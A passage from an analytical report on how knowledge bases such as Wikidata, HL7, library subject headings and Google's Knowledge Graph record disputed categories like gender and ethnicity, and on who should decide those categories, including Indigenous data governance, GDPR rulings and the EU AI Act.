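For Hastiin Tł'a, a Diné (Navajo) weaver and healer, the simple query returns "nádleehi", a Diné gender. No statement by Tł'a about this survives. The evidence is that Tł'a combined weaving with ceremonial healing, which only nádleehi were allowed to do. The qualifier "assumed" marks the gender as an inference, but the simple query omits the qualifier, so the inference looks as certain as a public declaration.

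A knowledge base could avoid this loss by having separate properties for recorded gender and self-identified gender. A simple query for Hall's recorded gender would then return "female", and the property's name would show the basis for that value. But as with the separate fields for Tarn, anyone writing a program that uses a single "gender" value has to choose between them.

The qualifiers do solve the problem of Bea, the invented trans novelist who was missing from narrow queries for women. Her gender would be "female", and a separate property would record that she is trans. Illmer and colleagues also place all genders on one level, so hijra and nádleehi are not subclasses of "non-binary". This avoids imposing a Western umbrella term, but a researcher comparing the number of non-binary people across countries has to decide which genders to include.

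Researchers also need time to find the evidence. In their project on women's work in British archaeology, history and heritage between 1870 and 1950, James, Katherine and Amara record someone as a woman if a source uses "Mrs" or "Miss", or if she attended a girls' school or ladies' college. If a source gives only initials, they do not assume that the person was a man, even in a field where most people were. They investigate the name and enter "unknown value" if they find no evidence. This is much slower than guessing from first names, as Wikidata's early bots did.

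### Unknown, not applicable and withheld

An empty field can mean that nobody asked, that the question does not apply or that the person refused to answer. Common standards distinguish some of these cases, but the standards below have no code for a refusal.

| Standard | Not known | Not applicable | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 5218, codes for sex | 0 | 9 | no code |
| vCard, for electronic business cards | U | N | no code |
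| German National Library's authority file | "not known" | no code | no code |

HL7 permits "unknown" for the gender identity of an infant or an uncommunicative patient, but also for a child whose parents do not want to specify one. Suppose 12 of a clinic's patients were never asked their gender and 8 declined to answer. If staff enter "unknown" for both groups, a nurse who sets out to complete the records will ask all 20, including the 8 who already declined.

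The distinction also matters for statistics. Patients whom a receptionist forgot to ask may be typical of the rest, but those who declined to answer may have done so for reasons related to their gender. Their answers would then be "missing not at random", as data on ethnic groups seems to be in Wikidata.

A code for "declined" has one advantage over a qualifier. It occupies the field itself, so a simple query for the patient's gender returns "declined". Analysts still have to preserve that answer, because a program that counts only the codes for male and female will discard it along with every other missing value.

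"Declined" would still not describe everyone who leaves the field empty. In an essay on CASTAC, a blog about the anthropology of science and technology, a writer who works with Two-Spirit elders and scholars argues that a blank can be a meaningful rejection of the question. Two-Spirit people's identities may involve gender, sexuality and their role in an Indigenous community, so a form that lists Two-Spirit only as a sexual orientation may leave them without an answer they accept. They have not refused to describe themselves, and "unknown" would not record their description. An option such as "none of these fit" would show the form's designers that the list is inadequate.

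Recording that someone declined to answer can expose them. If trans patients decline more often than others, a colleague or relative who sees "declined" in a record may infer that the patient is trans. HL7 recommends that systems support masking, which hides sensitive values from people without permission to see them. But a label such as "hidden" still reveals that the record contains something. Displaying "unknown" instead protects the patient better but is inaccurate.

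### Specialist vocabularies with links to general ones

A library or museum can keep using a general vocabulary and add terms from a specialist one. Homosaurus, a vocabulary of LGBTQ+ terms, distinguishes gender identity, gender expression and assigned gender. James and colleagues found that "assigned gender" best described most of their data, which came from what other people had written about the women. If a cataloguer keeps a Library of Congress heading and adds a Homosaurus term, readers can search by either, which they can't do if the cataloguer replaces the heading with a local one. However, a program that reads only Library of Congress headings won't pick up the added term, and the cataloguer has two vocabularies to learn and keep up to date.

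The DE-BIAS vocabulary covers disputed words that already appear in the descriptions of European heritage collections. It links each term to an explanation of the problem, advice on how to handle the term and sometimes an alternative (Rose and Isaac, *The DE-BIAS Vocabulary and Knowledge Graph*). A collection can display the explanation beside the original description without rewriting it. Several participants in the project's workshops preferred this, because replacing the words would remove evidence of past discrimination.

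The vocabulary had 687 terms in December 2024: 220 English, 163 German, 161 Dutch, 75 French and 68 Italian. Its editors kept a separate list for each language because a word can be offensive in one and not in another. "Queer" is on the English list because it has a history as an insult in English, but it is not on the Italian list because Italians adopted it recently and only in its positive sense. This makes the lists hard to compare. The German list also has more on antisemitism and the Dutch list more on colonialism, partly because the workshops in those languages covered different topics.

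About a quarter of the terms are offensive only in some contexts. "Race" may refer to human races or to cycling, so the project's software uses a language model to check the surrounding text before flagging the word. The database has one marker for these ambiguous terms and another for terms that the software should ignore. The documentation's reference tables swap the two definitions, so a programmer who relied on them could make the software ignore the wrong terms. OMOP's "gender" column has a similar mismatch between its name and its description.

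Software usually expects a vocabulary to have a preferred label for each concept, but DE-BIAS has none because its editors did not want to present an offensive word as the preferred term. A program that looks up the preferred label gets no result, so programmers have to adapt their tools to use the concept's title or explanation instead. The public sees the explanation only if a museum's website displays it. If the site shows just the old catalogue text, visitors will see the word without any sign that people object to it.

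Scholars can also keep their own categories and link the items to Wikidata. *A Cypher Knowledge Graph of British Imperial Territorial Evolution* (Clifford, 2026) does this for 314 colonial territories and 433 princely states. The database has its own classes, such as protectorate, dominion and princely state, but each territory also has a Wikidata identifier. Other historians can use the identifier to combine this data with theirs without adopting Wikidata's classes. Clifford cites as a precedent LINCS, a Canadian project on cultural data, which uses Wikidata's identifiers where they exist but controls its own categories. LINCS took this approach partly because of objections to how Wikidata handles gender.

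The same simple query returns Clifford's category on his database and the Wikidata editors' category on Wikidata. Together the two databases preserve the disagreement, but a program has to query both to find it. An entirely separate scheme would make comparison harder, since James and colleagues point out that other researchers could not find such data through standard searches or easily connect it to their own.

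Clifford also had to check the Wikidata identifiers by hand, because the AI coding agent he used regularly invented them. Some colonies had no Wikidata item of their own, so he used the item for the island or the modern state and added a note. A program that follows the identifier but ignores the note could attach a modern country's population to a colony that ended a century ago.

### More categories, more judgments

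Adding a category requires someone to decide which differences matter. One critic in the OMOP discussion asked who would decide which genders were official and who would maintain the list. HL7's division between clinical sex and gender identity is useful in a hospital, but Illmer and colleagues mention feminist scholars who think nobody can firmly separate sex from gender. The Two-Spirit author on CASTAC would have trouble with any form that asks about gender and sexuality separately, no matter how many options it offered for each.

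A standard can also leave the decision to its users. The slides for *Modelling Gender Diversity* describe how CIDOC CRM, an international standard for museum data, removed its class and property for gender in 2001. The group responsible argued that there was "nothing more important about gender than about any other properties" for grouping people. Museums can still classify a person by gender under a general "type" property. The standard no longer favours a particular list of genders, but two museums may create lists that do not match, which would make a query across both harder to write.

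Detailed categories can also make people identifiable. Suppose a clinic has 3,000 patients, including 12 who are non-binary, and publishes a table of how many patients have depression by gender and age group. With six age groups, each has two non-binary patients on average. If the table shows that both non-binary patients in their forties have depression, anyone who knows one of them learns that person's diagnosis, even though the table contains no names.

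Recording sex at birth and gender identity in separate fields carries this risk even when no category is rare. Kim's entries, "female" for sex at birth and "man" for gender identity, are both common, but together they show that he is trans. The same combination lets his doctor plan the right screening and researchers study the health of trans men.

The clinic can restrict access to the detailed values and merge small groups before publishing. Merging usually produces a category called "other", which Illmer and colleagues reject as stigmatising. It also replaces several different answers with one. If the clinic publishes "other" for the 12 non-binary patients, researchers cannot tell from the table how their answers differed, although the clinic still has the detailed values.

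## Who should decide the categories

Every technique for recording disagreement leaves somebody in charge of the categories. HL7's members decided that a health record needs five fields for sex and gender, and a clinic's manager decides whether to list 12 non-binary patients as "other" in published figures. Open communities, professional standards bodies, governments, the companies that run the products and the people described all have a serious claim to decide.

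### How Wikidata decides

An editor who wants a new property in Wikidata proposes it on a public page, with a reason and examples of use. Under Wikidata's instructions, the discussion must last at least a week and reach consensus. An administrator or a "property creator" (an editor with extra technical rights) then adds the property. Fraunhofer's *Properties in Wikidata*, which copies Wikidata's help text, says a proposal must have some supporters and "no or very few opponents".

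Wikidata editors propose deletions on a separate page and raise policy questions in a "request for comment". According to Wikidata's *Requests for comment*, any editor who took no part in the discussion can close it if the community has reached consensus or has clearly failed to, usually after about 30 days.

The proposal procedure covers only some schema choices. Adding a property, even one for a football statistic, requires a proposal, but subclass links are ordinary statements on items, which anyone can edit without one. These included the link between "transgender female" and "female".

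For *Agreeing and Disagreeing in Collaborative Knowledge Graph Construction* (2023), Koutsiana, Yadav and colleagues collected more than 480,000 discussions from before the end of 2021 and closely read 69, divided equally among proposals, deletions and requests for comment. Proposals were the calmest. Two or three votes were often enough to create a property, and only 2 of the 21 discussions they judged controversial were about new properties. Thirteen of the 21 ended without consensus, compared with 18 of the other 48. One person classified the discussions, and with so few cases, the true share of controversial discussions that end without consensus could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 80%.

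If editors can't agree on a change, the existing schema usually stays. This favours whoever designed it, because a handful of people can create a property in a week but its critics need broad agreement to remove it. Editors created the gender property in two days, while three attempts to merge "mother" and "father" into "parent" failed. There are also practical reasons for caution about deletions. In one discussion, an editor warned that deleting a property would break articles on the Hungarian Wikipedia, which displayed its data.

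The best argument for this system is that anyone can join in and the whole discussion stays public. Koutsiana and colleagues call the community inclusive, partly because other editors ignored the arguments of only about 2% of participants. But this figure leaves out people who never took part. A quarter of participants made a reasonable point in one or two posts and then left. Editors most often disagreed by citing a counterexample, such as a similar case or an existing policy. This puts newcomers who know a lot about gender but little about Wikidata's precedents at a disadvantage.

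### Who edits Wikidata

*Wikidata Community Survey 2021* (Dittrich, 2021) reports 872 answers to a survey by Wikimedia Deutschland. There appears to be no newer survey of Wikidata's editors alone, but Wiki Education's *Wikipedia is missing people and perspectives* (2025) has more recent figures for Wikipedia's editors.

| Survey | Men | Women | Non-binary or gender diverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Wikimedia projects, 2020 | 87% | 12% | under 1.8% |
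| Wikidata, 2021 | 75% | 16% | 2.9% |
| Wikipedia, reported in 2025 | 80% | 14% | 5% |

Wikidata's share of men is lower partly because the gender of 6% of respondents is unknown. Without them, men made up 80%. Lydia Pintscher, who leads work on Wikidata at Wikimedia Deutschland, says in TechInformed's *Lydia Pintscher, portfolio lead, Wikidata* (2025) that Wikidata's contributors are only "slightly" more diverse than Wikipedia's. The Wikimedia Foundation announced on its *Community Insights* page that the next full survey of all projects would take place in 2026.

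The geographical imbalance is just as large. In Dittrich's survey, 76% of respondents lived in the Global North and 16% in the Global South, yet close to 80% of internet users live in the Global South, according to Wikimedia Deutschland's *WikidataCon 2021*. The survey percentages are approximate because respondents chose to take part, but this is very unlikely to have reversed the imbalance.

The survey also raised the same problem it was meant to help with, because respondents could type any gender or country and Dittrich then had to sort their answers into categories. Some entered the Basque Country, which Wikidata's editors do not accept as a country of citizenship. Dittrich considered using fixed lists next time but noted that they would exclude answers such as "non-binary-female".

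Wikidata has about 24,000 active registered editors a month, but Koutsiana and colleagues cite research from 2017 in which 2% of registered editors made 95% of the edits. Dittrich found at most a weak link between gender and the number of edits, so the gender imbalance among editors seems to arise mainly before people start editing.

Critics also fear that organised groups can take over an open project. The Signpost (2026), a newspaper by and for Wikipedia's editors, reports that a *New York Post* editorial accused "factions of fanatic editors", possibly backed by states, of controlling the encyclopedia. The editorial cited the ban on Wikipedia's co-founder Larry Sanger as evidence, which is weak support for a claim about states. A more ordinary danger is that nobody checks the edits. In November 2012 an anonymous user vandalised Wikidata's description of "transgender" with an insult, and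 Metilli and Paolini found that nobody remarked on it for a year.

Defenders can answer that Wikidata logs every change, so outsiders can investigate such accusations. *Wikidata's Worldview* (Iliadis and Gonzalez, 2025) maps the knowledge base's top-level classes and criticises, among other things, two separate items for justice and a class called "Bad" that covered both environmental dangers and fictional characters. It also reports that "notable work" was mostly associated with Western literature, which may be a gap in coverage rather than a fault in the category. Nobody outside Google could map its Knowledge Graph this way. But a public log helps only if people from the groups concerned have the time and confidence to read it and object.

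### Professional standards bodies

The World Health Organization (WHO) maintains the International Classification of Diseases, which doctors, insurers and statisticians use to code illnesses. Experts can weigh evidence that a volunteer might misread, and hospitals in different countries can compare records only if the codes mean the same thing. In the current edition, ICD-11, WHO moved the diagnosis for trans people from the chapter on mental disorders to one on sexual health and renamed it "gender incongruence". Two psychiatrists could agree about every patient and still disagree about that move because they give different weight to stigma.

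The main objection to leaving categories to experts is that medical training does not qualify anyone to settle questions of value. Some trans people want no diagnosis. The WHO kept one partly because many health systems will not pay for treatment without a diagnostic code. Doctors understand this problem well, but it affects patients more directly.

WHO lets users of its classification propose a new entry, a deletion or a rearrangement of the hierarchy, and its *User Guide* explains how. Other users can see each proposal once it is submitted. A patient group can propose a change if it can write in the terms of the classification, but WHO decides which proposals to accept. After WHO had made its choices for the edition, its member states voted to adopt it as a whole.

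Standards bodies also pass some of the hardest questions to governments. ISO, for example, leaves Taiwan's status to the United Nations, where Taiwan's government has no vote.

### Governments

Governments can claim a public mandate that neither volunteers nor experts have. Voters can remove them, and courts can overrule them. They also create some of the facts being categorized, since a person is a citizen of Norland only if Norland's law makes them one. Governments can also fund careful testing, such as the US Census Bureau's tests before the federal standard on race changed in 2024.

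Governments can use official categories to deny that a group exists. Myanmar's government does not recognise the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, as one of the country's ethnic groups. In the 2014 census, officials refused to count people under that name and told them to register as "Bengali", which implied that they were foreigners. A knowledge base that copied the census would also have omitted the Rohingya as a group, even though every number had an official source.

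Even an elected government's choice of categories may affect people who cannot vote for it. The renaming of the Gulf of Mexico reached library catalogues in countries whose citizens have no vote in the United States. The long dispute over "Illegal aliens" also showed that a legislature can influence a vocabulary without passing a law about it. One reasonable response is to let each government decide the categories only for its own records. The United States can decide what its agencies call the gulf, and everyone else can record that decision as an American one. This protects foreign readers, but it would not have helped the Rohingya, whose own government was the problem.

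### Companies: schema.org and Google

Google, Microsoft and Yahoo launched schema.org in 2011, and the Russian search company Yandex joined soon afterwards. Website owners use this shared vocabulary to tell search engines what a page describes, such as a recipe or a person. Anyone can propose or criticise a term in a public forum on the software site GitHub, but a steering group decides what goes into the vocabulary. The group includes people from the founding companies and the web standards organisation W3C, as well as a few individual contributors.

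The vocabulary's "gender" property offers the values "Male" and "Female" but accepts free text for anyone else. This lets a website describe a non-binary person, although software can count the two listed values more easily than hundreds of different phrases. The "nationality" property takes a country, so it cannot properly record a novelist's Basque identity.

Much less is known about the categories in Google's Knowledge Graph. Google has named some of its sources, and its public search tool for the graph labels results with schema.org types, but the company has not published the rules staff use to create or change its internal categories. Iliadis, Ford and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Media*, describe interviews with ten people who had built such systems of categories at large internet firms. One spoke of having become "the semantic guardians". The interviewees were somewhat disillusioned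 and described intractable problems with meaning, which suggests that they do not see their categories as neutral facts. These ten interviews cannot show how Google in particular makes decisions.

There are practical reasons to let companies decide the categories. A company knows what its users search for, can fix errors quickly, and is responsible for what its product displays. It would be odd if a search engine could not decide which facts to show under a city's name. But a company's interests differ from those of the people described. An advertiser may want everyone sorted into a few large groups, and a short answer may please most users even if it offends a minority.

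Someone who disagrees has few options. Google offers the feedback form that Ford and Graham criticised. A person or organisation can also verify their identity and suggest changes to the box about them, but Google decides whether to accept them. Both routes concern individual facts, and there appears to be no public procedure for arguing that a category itself is wrong.

Companies can point out that a dissatisfied user searching for Jerusalem may go elsewhere, but the city's residents cannot stop others from using Google. Website owners' choices are also limited, because search engines may ignore any terms they invent. Google tells developers to rely on its own documentation, not schema.org's, to learn which terms affect its results.

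### The people described

The people in a category know more about what it means to them, and they suffer most from a bad one. Indigenous peoples have developed this argument furthest. In 2019 the Global Indigenous Data Alliance, a network of Indigenous researchers and organisations, published the CARE principles:

- Collective benefit: Indigenous peoples should benefit from the use of data about them.
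- Authority to control: they should govern such data, including how others represent them in it.
- Responsibility: those who use the data should show how it supports the people concerned.
- Ethics: Indigenous people's rights and wellbeing should be the main concern at every stage.

The Global Indigenous Data Alliance wrote the CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance in response to the FAIR principles, a widely used standard that scientific data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. A database of sacred sites could meet the FAIR standard and still do harm by helping strangers find the sites. The CARE principles have no legal force and don't specify who should approve a category, so each institution has to write its own procedure for applying them.

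In one such procedure, a community attaches digital labels to records of its heritage. The Library of Congress holds recordings of Passamaquoddy songs and stories that a researcher made on wax cylinders in 1890. The Passamaquoddy, whose homeland includes part of Maine, have added labels to these recordings to explain, in their own terms, who the material belongs to and how visitors should treat it.

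The Māori Subject Headings, or Ngā Upoko Tukutuku, go further because they replace the structure as well as the words. New Zealand's National Library maintains them with the country's library association and Te Rōpū Whakahau, an organisation of Māori who work in libraries and information management. The headings are in Māori, with notes explaining their scope. Their hierarchy of broad and narrow terms follows a Māori view of the world, whereas a translation of the Library of Congress list would have kept the American hierarchy.

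Cataloguers can add a Māori heading to a record beside the Library of Congress one, with a code for the list it came from, so no library abroad has to change anything. This has the same drawbacks as adding Homosaurus terms.

Self-description has limits, since Hay'at Tahrir al-Sham would not have classified itself as a terrorist group and a company could reject the label "polluter". The argument for self-description is strongest for identities such as gender and ethnicity, where a person's own account is a large part of the evidence, and weakest for conduct that harms others, because the victims also have a claim to be heard.

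### When a group disagrees with itself

In the 1997 dispute over letting people choose more than one race on US forms, both the multiracial marchers and the civil rights groups could claim to speak for the people described. Anyone who asks "the community" to decide must first choose whom to ask, and established organisations are easier to find than people who have left or never joined them. In New Zealand, Te Rōpū Whakahau brings Māori expertise to the headings, but it is a professional organisation rather than an assembly of the tribes, which differ in dialect and tradition.

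Suppose an invented people has 1,000 adults. 600 call themselves Veren, 300 prefer Osk, an older name, and 100 reject both as names given by outsiders. A library that needs one heading can reasonably choose "Veren" and refer readers to it from "Osk". A database of persons can record each member's own choice, so it doesn't need a single name. Applying the majority's name to everyone would mislabel 400 people just to keep the entries uniform.

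The library should still publish the fact that 400 people disagreed, and set a date to ask again. Otherwise the next cataloguer will take "Veren" for the group's settled view. A private survey would be better than a public meeting, because members may not want to contradict their leaders openly.

Some categories describe several groups with conflicting interests. The class "female" in Wikidata describes trans women and all other women, and these women disagree about whether it should refer to sex or gender. Letting the people described decide would not resolve this disagreement, because they include people on every side.

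### Defining, applying and consulting

The five answers conflict less than they seem to, because "deciding the categories" includes defining a category, applying it to a person, and choosing which source an AI model consults. These tasks don't all have to belong to the same institution.

| Power | Example | Who should hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Defining a category | what "non-binary" includes | an open standards process in which the groups described have reserved seats |
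| Applying it to a person | whether Sam Oriel is non-binary | for identities, the person; for legal status, the authority concerned; for accusations, a named source |
| Choosing a model's source | whether a chatbot consults Wikidata or a national register | the developer, who should tell users which source it chose |

A definition has to work for many people, so no individual can control it. Writing one also takes technical skill, since a well-meant change to a class can remove people from every list. Standards bodies and communities like Wikidata's have that skill, but they have too few members from the groups they describe. Reserving seats for those groups would help more than an open invitation that few accept.

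Applying a category to someone requires knowledge of that person, and Wikidata's discussions offer little protection against mistakes. Koutsiana and colleagues cite a Wikimedia study in which 95% of items had only one editor each. They also report that only 0.02% of items have a discussion page, compared with 27% of Wikipedia's articles. Editors may therefore argue for months about which genders to allow, and then one person or a bot chooses among them for a stranger. For a living person's gender or ethnicity, the safest rule is still to follow that person's public statements and otherwise leave the field empty, even though this makes statistics less complete.

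A person's control over their own label should not extend to everything recorded about them. Kim, the hypothetical trans man, can say that he is a man, but his laboratory has to choose the reference range for his blood test. A minister can describe her own ethnicity but cannot delete the record that the UN once listed her. For records like these, a source and a date matter more than the subject's consent.

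Wikidata's editors also argue about sources. Seventeen of them debated for six months, in 73 posts, whether to accept Find a Grave, a website written by volunteers, as evidence for a date of death. A developer that connects a chatbot to one knowledge base makes a similar choice for all the chatbot's users, usually without public discussion. The developer should have this power because it is responsible for the product. It should also let users switch sources when the answer depends on the source, as the answer for Tarn does.

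### Notice, reasons, history, appeal and exit

Whoever decides, good procedure can limit the damage from a bad decision. The table compares five safeguards in four of the systems.

| Safeguard | Wikidata | Library of Congress | schema.org | Google's Knowledge Graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public notice | a week for new properties; none for subclass links | monthly lists; no comment period for Lake Ontario | public proposals | none known |
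| Stated reasons | public discussion, though some votes have no reason | sources cited in proposals | public discussion | none known |
| Version history | every edit | published lists of changes | numbered releases | none public |
| Appeal | a new discussion | a new proposal to the same institution | a new proposal to the same steering group | feedback on individual facts |
| Another vocabulary | anyone may copy and change the data | local headings, at a cost | own terms, which search engines may ignore | another search engine |

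Public notice is useful only if it reaches the people affected in time. The week that Wikidata allows is short for an organisation that has to consult its members, and cataloguers had one day to comment on the Gulf of Mexico. Notice should also depend on a change's effects. A single edit that removed one subclass link changed the result of every wide query for women. Software could count how many people a change would add to or remove from a class, and require a discussion above some threshold, such as 100. Choosing the threshold would itself be a value judgment, and it should be lower for small groups, since a change affecting 50 people could remove most of a minority from its class.

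When the people who decide a category give their reasons, critics can tell whether the dispute is factual. If the Library of Congress writes that it follows the Board on Geographic Names, critics know that new evidence about what books call the gulf will not change the Library's decision. Wikidata's editors can vote without giving a reason, so a proposal may fail without its author learning what to change.

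A version history lets researchers reconstruct a mistake, as Metilli and Paolini did with the missing link, but it helps users little unless results also include a version. A 2015 list of women novelists should include its date and the class rules used to produce it, so that a reader in 2026 can see why Bea is missing.

Appeal is the weakest safeguard in all four systems, because objections go back to the people or institution that made the decision. An independent reviewer could at least check whether the decision followed the published rules and whether the affected groups had a chance to respond. The reviewer should not substitute their own view on, for example, the definition of gender, because the dispute would then move to who appoints the reviewer.

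The freedom to use another vocabulary protects institutions better than individuals. A library in Toronto can restore "Lake Ontario" if it pays for the work, but a woman whose ethnicity is wrong in Wikidata cannot remove herself from the database. The right to correct the statement matters more to her than the right to copy the data.

### What the law reaches

The closest thing to such a right is Article 16 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It lets a person require an organisation to correct inaccurate personal data about them and to complete incomplete data, for example by adding a statement. The regulation also restricts the use of especially sensitive data, a category that includes ethnic origin, health and sexual orientation but not gender. One exception, for data that a person has clearly made public, resembles Wikidata's rule for ethnic groups.

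The EU's Court of Justice applied Article 16 of the GDPR to gender in *Deldits* in March 2025. Hungary had recognised an Iranian trans man as a refugee but registered him as female. The court held that the authority had to correct the entry if it was inaccurate, and that it could ask for reasonable evidence but not for proof of surgery. It also held that the accuracy of data depends on the purpose for which the organisation collected it.

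That test suits well-defined fields. Kim could demand a correction if a field for his current gender contained "female". He would have a weaker case against a field that records what his birth certificate says. For Wikidata's "sex or gender" field, nobody can say with confidence which purpose a particular value served, so the legal question is ambiguous too.

The French railway company SNCF Connect required customers to choose "Monsieur" or "Madame" when buying a ticket online. Mousse, an association that defends LGBT people's rights, objected. In January 2025 the Court of Justice held that a company does not need this information to sell a train ticket and could greet customers without it, relying on the rule that organisations should collect no more data than necessary. An organisation may therefore have to stop requiring a field, but the judgment did not give people a right to more options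 within it.

Data-protection law does not address most of the disputes in this field. It covers only living individuals, so it does not apply to disputes about the dead, Crimea or the Māori as a people. It makes exceptions for journalism, scholarship and archives, and it is harder to apply to volunteers who edit an American foundation's database than to a Hungarian register. If Sam Oriel challenged the value "male" in Schema A, the organisation could probably comply by deleting the value or attaching a note, without adding "non-binary" to the list.

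Laws set categories directly in some sectors. The US standard for racial categories binds federal agencies, and the rules for certified health-record software briefly required fields for gender identity. Neither governs a general knowledge base such as Wikidata or Google's.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, addresses this subject indirectly. Its rules for high-risk systems, such as some that select job applicants, cover the design choices behind training data, assumptions about what the data represent, and checks for bias. A two-value gender field could count as such a design choice. The Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The summary may show that a model was trained on Wikidata, but not which class tree it learned or which source it uses to answer a question.

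AI developers' policies mostly concern the answers their models give. OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which sets out how its models should behave, asks them to describe significant views fairly on questions with several perspectives. A model that follows this instruction might mention Norland's claim to Tarn if it has information about that claim. No major developer appears to have published rules for choosing between knowledge bases with conflicting categories, or for retrieving the qualifiers that indicate a dispute.
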